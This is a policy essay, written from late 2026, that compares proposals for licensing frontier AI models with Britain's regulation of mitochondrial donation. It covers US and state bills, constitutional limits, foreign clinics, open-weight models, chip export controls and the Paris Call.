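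The main bill before Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. The draft would have written the government's testing unit, CAISI, into law and created independent organisations to verify developers' work. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. In July the sponsors introduced the draft's frontier section separately as the FRONTIER Act, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

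Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, they would also publish a risk report "before or when" they release a model. The report could therefore appear on the day of release, which would leave no time for approval.

| | Outside checks | How a model could be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation | Expert panel, then the HFEA's committees | Unlawful until the HFEA gives permission |
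| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or testers they license | The government blocks it through a set procedure |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly independent audit | No approval step before release |

A compulsory review can also be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The review would therefore protect the public only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

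States have moved faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require independent evaluations of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) warns that the provision will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 5 January.

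Britain has no AI bill, although it could have used its embryo law as a model. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in November for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and he has indicated that international principles should come before a domestic bill. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, imagined the same order in an earlier scenario, but it now suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting at home may be better. British history supports that view, since Parliament did not wait for other countries before passing the embryo law in 1990 or allowing mitochondrial donation in 2015. A working domestic law would also give Burnham a specific proposal to offer other countries.

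### Capture and delay

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make small custom models cannot.

A law can exempt those firms. The FRONTIER Act sets lighter duties for smaller developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. But a small model can be dangerous too, so an exemption should depend on what the model can do as well as on who made it. Sacks's suspicion is more persuasive when applied to the October draft, in which Anthropic proposed rules for stopping its own products. The HFEA based its standards for embryologists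 partly on the results of the one clinic ready to apply, but the HFEA's own staff wrote them.

Delay is the harder objection. Britain first used the power to lift the ban seven years after creating it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 bills in Congress had reached the House floor. The same month, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it. Its signatories said they did not see this as a replacement for government action and were responding to the speed of events.

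Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. The British arrangement has an advantage here because the regulator handles each later case, but legislators must still agree once on the principle.

### American constitutional limits

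Congress could not copy the British vote exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Lifting an AI ban for one class of model would therefore require an ordinary law, which the president could veto. Congress could commit in advance to a quick vote without amendments, as it has done for trade agreements, or leave the decision to an agency.

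The First Amendment creates a different problem. American courts presume that a "prior restraint", an order that stops people from publishing something in advance, is unconstitutional. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled, and two older cases about software point in different directions:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeal judges held that the government could not require a licence to publish an encryption program's source code. They objected partly to the officials' unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew that ruling in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules first.
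- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

A ban on models that can disable a power grid looks more like the DVD case. Developers who publish their models' parameters probably have a stronger claim to be speaking than companies that sell access to a model, because selling access is also providing a service.

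Even if courts treated a model release as speech, some licensing could survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must act within a short fixed time, go to court itself and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft follows that pattern, so the court hearing that critics disliked makes it easier to defend legally. The secret federal framework looks much more vulnerable, because it gives officials wide discretion without a published standard. A law could keep the deadline and the hearing but require the government to prove less than imminent disaster, provided it regulated models' capabilities rather than the content of their output.

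### Banning something already in use

The biggest difference between the two fields is that mitochondrial donation started out banned, while AI was legal from the start. Having to wait for the ban to be lifted gave the Newcastle researchers a reason to produce the evidence, and no patients lost a treatment they already had. AI developers earn money while legislators deliberate. A general ban on AI today would take tools away from more than a billion people, and no legislature is likely to pass one.

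The better precedent is the original 1990 Act. By then, IVF babies had been born in Britain for 12 years. Parliament kept IVF legal under licence and banned steps beyond existing practice, such as keeping an embryo in the laboratory past 14 days. It also acted while the field was small. According to the HFEA, about 6,000 patients had IVF in 1991, and almost nine times as many did in 2021.

An AI law on this pattern would give existing models temporary licences. It would forbid anyone to use or release a model without permission if that model beat a named reference model by a set margin on tests of dangerous abilities. Legislators could then vote to open whole classes of model or use to licensing, and the regulator would judge when a particular model was ready. The ban would take nothing away from the public, because it would begin with models that companies have not yet released.

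Some of the people building those models might welcome the ban. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. But the companies would also lose the use of those models for their own research, which would cause most of the resistance. The ban would also protect the lead of whoever had the best licensed model when it began, so the regulator would have to judge newcomers by the same tests and deadlines.

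### A Warnock inquiry for AI

Some writers on AI want to copy how Britain decided which work on embryos needed permission. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, presents the Warnock committee as an example for AI in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). The committee's 16 members could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, but within two years most of them had accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research.

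That limit is partly arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a laboratory has kept to it. Burnham's principle that humans must always control AI does not yet have a limit that can be checked in this way. An inquiry could look for one, such as a rule that no model may train its successor unless named people approve each stage.

Harding's example has limits. The Warnock report did not settle the argument over embryo research, which three members of the committee opposed entirely. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned such research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. Parliament passed the Act six years after the report. An inquiry into AI would have to work much faster, and Parliament could set up a temporary licensing body in the meantime, as Lord Winstanley suggested for embryos in 1984.

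Public deliberation on AI has already taken place on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss Europe's policy on AI. These exercises showed that people with no technical background can debate the subject usefully, but participants were not asked to decide whether a particular kind of model should be lawful.

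Participants in the HFEA's 2012 dialogue considered two named techniques, and ministers received their conclusions before drafting the regulations. A legislature could do the same for AI. It could ask a citizens' panel about one specific permission, such as public access to a model that can break into well-defended networks, and publish the panel's answer before the vote.

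## Clinics and AI developers beyond a regulator's reach

The HFEA can license only clinics in the United Kingdom. Doctors elsewhere have reported at least 16 births after mitochondrial donation, twice as many as Newcastle. Most of the parents wanted it to treat infertility, a use British law does not allow. The practice still spread slowly, for reasons that apply only partly to AI.

| Country | Technique and purpose | Reported births | Who approved it |
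|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, with laboratory work in New York | MST, to avoid Leigh syndrome | 1 | The clinic's own ethics board in Mexico |
| Ukraine | PNT, mainly for infertility | At least 9 | A professional society; a national ethics review came later |
| Greece | MST, for infertility | 6 | The national fertility authority and a hospital ethics board |
| United Kingdom | PNT, to avoid mitochondrial disease | 8 | HFEA |

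### One embryo, two countries

In April 2016 a patient of John Zhang, the head of a New York fertility clinic, gave birth to a boy, the first child born after MST. The patient, from Jordan, had lost four pregnancies, and two of her children had died of Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease that damages the brain. News of the birth broke that September. Zhang told a reporter that his team had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

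Zhang probably meant that no Mexican law dealt specifically with the technique. But Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, point to a federal regulation that allows research on assisted fertilisation only to overcome infertility that cannot be solved any other way. Zhang's patient could become pregnant, so they concluded that his team had broken the regulation.

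Zhang's team then revealed that it had altered the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to its clinic in Guadalajara, as Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in an update. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022) reports that these facts led the pair to conclude that Mexican law did not apply to the work after all.

American law could reach the work done in New York. In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) wrote that his firm had made a genetically modified embryo in the United States, exported it and only afterwards asked for a meeting about a clinical trial. The request was dated 22 April 2016, 16 days after the birth. BioNews reported that Zhang had also kept marketing the technique after agreeing not to. Gizmodo's *The FDA Is Cracking Down on the Doctor* reported that he had said it could cost up to $100,000. The FDA listed violations in its letter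 but imposed no penalty and took no further action.

Conservative politicians in Mexico cited the case as a reason to pass a restrictive bill on assisted reproduction quickly, despite its flaws. The bill would have banned all experiments on embryos.

### How evidence crossed borders

The British expert panel interviewed Zhang by video before its 2016 report. According to the HFEA, 5.7% of the mitochondrial DNA in the embryo was mutated, somewhat more than other groups had carried over with MST. Other researchers had proposed that above 5%, the mutated share could in theory grow by chance. Levels in the baby's tissues ranged from undetectable to 9.23%. Zhang had used an electric pulse to fuse the mother's chromosomes with the donor's egg, a method other researchers had dropped because their embryos survived poorly.

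The panel said it had too few details and too few cases to draw general conclusions from the birth. The only other human pregnancy in its evidence, the PNT case in which the twins died, was also the work of Zhang, with colleagues in China. China's health ministry prohibited the technique as an infertility treatment in 2003 in response to that case. All the panel's evidence from pregnancies after MST or PNT therefore came from one doctor working outside British rules. The panel was right to use this evidence but give it little weight, because ignoring it would have protected nobody.

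A Greek trial also used British evidence to reassure prospective patients. Its public summary, ISRCTN's *Spindle transfer for the treatment of infertility problems* (2018), told them that reviews convened by the HFEA had found "no compelling reason" to think such techniques unsafe. The British panel had been considering families at risk of a serious disease. The reassurance did not apply to infertile couples with healthy mitochondria, because their child would take the same risk of an unknown side effect without gaining any protection from disease.

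### Infertility treatment in Ukraine and Greece

In January 2017, the Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv announced the birth of a girl after PNT. The clinic then formed a company with Zhang's team. The company charged Ukrainian patients about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000, and at least one patient came from Sweden. Johnson and Bowman found that the ethics commission of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences approved a trial only in December 2018, nearly two years after the first birth. The commission reasoned that nobody could learn the effects on children without trying the technique on patients who consented.

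The clinic's early data, presented in 2019, showed no benefit for older women, and its own team recommended against offering them the treatment. By August 2021 it had published no peer-reviewed results from the trial, so other doctors could learn very little from an experiment that the patients had paid for.

The Greek trial was much better run. Embryotools, a company in Barcelona, worked on it with the Institute of Life, a clinic in Athens. Spanish law would have required a favourable report from a national commission and then permission from regional or local health authorities. In Greece, the national fertility authority could approve the trial under existing law, and did so four days before the news about Zhang's patient broke.

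The team treated 25 couples who had never achieved a pregnancy. Barcelona Science Park's *The world's first clinical trial of Maternal Spindle Transfer* (2023) reports that they had been through 159 IVF treatments between them. After 28 attempts at MST, doctors transferred 19 embryos, confirmed seven pregnancies and delivered six children. The announcement's headline said the trial "shows its efficacy", but the researchers wrote that such a claim would be premature. They had no comparison group, and the couples' lack of earlier pregnancies was partly a result of how the team chose them.

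One child's results mattered more for preventing mitochondrial disease than for treating infertility. The mother's share of the child's mitochondrial DNA rose from 0.8% at the blastocyst stage to about half at birth. This did not threaten the child because the mother had no mitochondrial disease. If all her mitochondrial DNA had carried a disease-causing mutation, the child's share of mutated DNA would have been close to the level at which many of these diseases appear.

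The Greek team published this result in February 2023, more than two years before Newcastle published anything on its patients. Families considering PNT in Britain therefore got their first public evidence of a large reversal in a living child from a trial the HFEA could not have licensed.

### A closed door in America, a staged one in Australia

Since late 2015 the US Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's annual budget that forbids the agency to acknowledge applications for research on embryos with heritable genetic changes, so any application counts as "not received". Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano pointed out that the wording arguably does not cover male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria, but an FDA spokesperson ruled out all such research at the time.

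Congress has renewed the clause every year. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* identifies it as section 734 of the bill for fiscal 2027. Daily Intake's *House Appropriations Committee Releases Report Explaining Subcommittee's Disposition to Food Law Topics* (2026) reports that the bill reached the Senate on 8 June 2026. American regulators may not look at the evidence on mitochondrial donation, so they have never rejected the technique on the evidence, and no experiment would change their answer.

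Australia adapted the British model instead. Maeve's Law, named after a girl with Leigh syndrome, took effect in October 2022 and has two stages:

1. **A clinical trial**, which the government expects to last 10 to 12 years. A national committee licenses it and approves each patient.
2. **Wider clinical use**, which can begin only if the trial shows that the treatment is safe and effective. The health minister must then act on expert advice, and Parliament can strike down the regulations.

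By 2023 a team led by Monash University had government funding for the trial, but it still had to write the protocols and obtain licences. Western Australia had not yet changed its state law, so the ban still applied there.

The Australian law improves on the British one in two ways, neither of which depends on the regulator's goodwill. It requires a formal trial, which opponents in Britain had complained was missing, and a review of the rules within seven years.

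### Why so few children were involved

Very few people can do this work. Zhang took part in the Chinese, Mexican and Ukrainian cases, and researchers from Oregon Health & Science University, which did much of the early work on MST, contributed to the Greek trial. Each treatment also needs donated eggs, a well-equipped laboratory and a patient willing to go through IVF, so even a reckless clinic can treat only a few women a month.

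Any physical harm from mitochondrial donation stays within the family. One child may fall ill, and a girl may later pass the problem on to her children. A clinic in Kyiv did not endanger anyone in Newcastle, so the HFEA could tolerate foreign clinics it had no power over.

### Building a model and using one

AI appears to meet the first condition, because few organisations can build a frontier model. Belfield argued in 2024 that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. He noted that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three suppliers, whereas each item subject to nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

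Better algorithms have since reduced the computing power a developer needs, which weakens his argument, as he accepted it would. Two frontier developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are also based in China, where US and UK regulators cannot license them.

More importantly, a person needs far less skill to use a dangerous model than to build one. Zhang's patients depended on him, but someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need its developer's help or permission, and can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

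The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

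This gap limits what a refusal can achieve. If open-weight models take nine months to match a closed model, refusing to license the closed one keeps its abilities from most criminals for about nine months. Engineers can use that time to repair vulnerable software, but the regulator has to plan for the day when anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

Refusing to license a model might also lengthen the gap that the refusal relies on. Developers can copy some of a rival's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation, and holding the rival's model back makes this harder.

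### Theft, and harm to bystanders

An embryologist who leaves Newcastle still needs a laboratory, donated eggs and patients to use the skill elsewhere, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only enough computers to run it and can pass on perfect copies. Belfield, citing the research organisation RAND, reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels, at which it could probably stop theft by criminal gangs and disloyal employees. That assessment is now two years old, and a regulator would need a fresh one before each approval, because a thief can ignore every condition in the model's licence.

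AI most clearly fails the condition about bystanders. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The victims had not chosen to use any of these models, and licensing British developers would not have protected them from the open ones.

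Japan's figures suggest the possible scale. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen nearly eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures do not count those separately.

The British agency also said the attacks were not of a new kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For now, ordinary defences may therefore protect better against foreign and open-weight models than any domestic approval process. An AI regulator could also learn from these attacks, as the British panel learned from Zhang's patient, because they show what people do with a given level of AI ability once nobody controls it, which laboratory tests can only estimate.

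### Licensing chips, and a call from Paris

The United States is trying to slow foreign developers by controlling the chips they need. Earlier rules restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

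The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would widen the gap between open and closed models, but the models Moonshot has already released would remain available, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

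The rule also depends on who the customer is, so a Chinese developer gains nothing from it by taking safety measures. Belfield proposed instead that countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would give governments a reason to adopt an approval system. It would also require the United States to sell chips to China if it were certified, which looks unlikely while Congress is considering stricter controls.

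The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security relies on promises. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

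Those absences matter more than the number of signatures because the American government is the only one that has forced a frontier model off the market, and China is home to the developers of the strongest open-weight models. The shared warnings could still be useful. Doctors elsewhere learned of the Greek reversal because the team published it, whereas AI companies have commercial reasons to keep an incident quiet. A promise to share warnings would be more useful if it specified which kinds of incident companies have to report and set a deadline of a few days.

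### Does strict approval drive work abroad?

Opponents of licensing often argue that it simply moves development to countries with weaker rules. Some cases in mitochondrial donation support this argument. Zhang transferred his embryo in Mexico because he could not legally do so in the United States. Embryotools took its trial to Greece because Spain's requirements were stricter, although it said it would seek Spanish approval later. American scientists helped with a Greek trial they could not have run at home.

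The Newcastle team, however, stayed in Britain, where it got its first research licence in 2005 and waited 12 years for permission to treat patients. Britain was strict too, but its researchers knew which experiments the panel wanted and had good reason to think that treatment might be approved. The Americans had no one to apply to. These few cases suggest that researchers leave when they see no route to approval and are more willing to wait when they see one. Newcastle also had less reason to hurry than a private company, since it is a university team treating patients on the NHS.

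AI companies have more money at stake than clinics, but moving abroad would help them less. A frontier developer depends on data centres, staff and customers that it cannot easily move. Laws can also apply to companies based elsewhere, as the EU's AI Act does to any company that offers a model in Europe. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export law, which would apply to a company trying to take its models abroad.

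China, the most likely destination, is not free of rules either. Its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It is unclear whether those standards will be strict, but a company that moved there expecting no rules could make the same mistake as Zhang.

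Customers are more likely than developers to leave. A business that can't get an American model this spring may download a Chinese one, much as the Swedish patient travelled to Kyiv. How many do so will depend on the length of the review. If closed models lead by nine months, a 12-day delay, like the one for GPT-5.6, would barely reduce the lead. A 15-week review, the HFEA's typical time for one patient, would use up more than a third of it.

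A country that introduces approval should therefore publish its criteria and set review deadlines that are short compared with its developers' lead over foreign competitors. It should also apply the same tests to foreign companies that sell access to their models in that country. These rules would not stop people from downloading open-weight models released abroad, so the regulator should measure those models' dangerous abilities as soon as the models are released and warn potential targets such as hospitals, banks and power companies.
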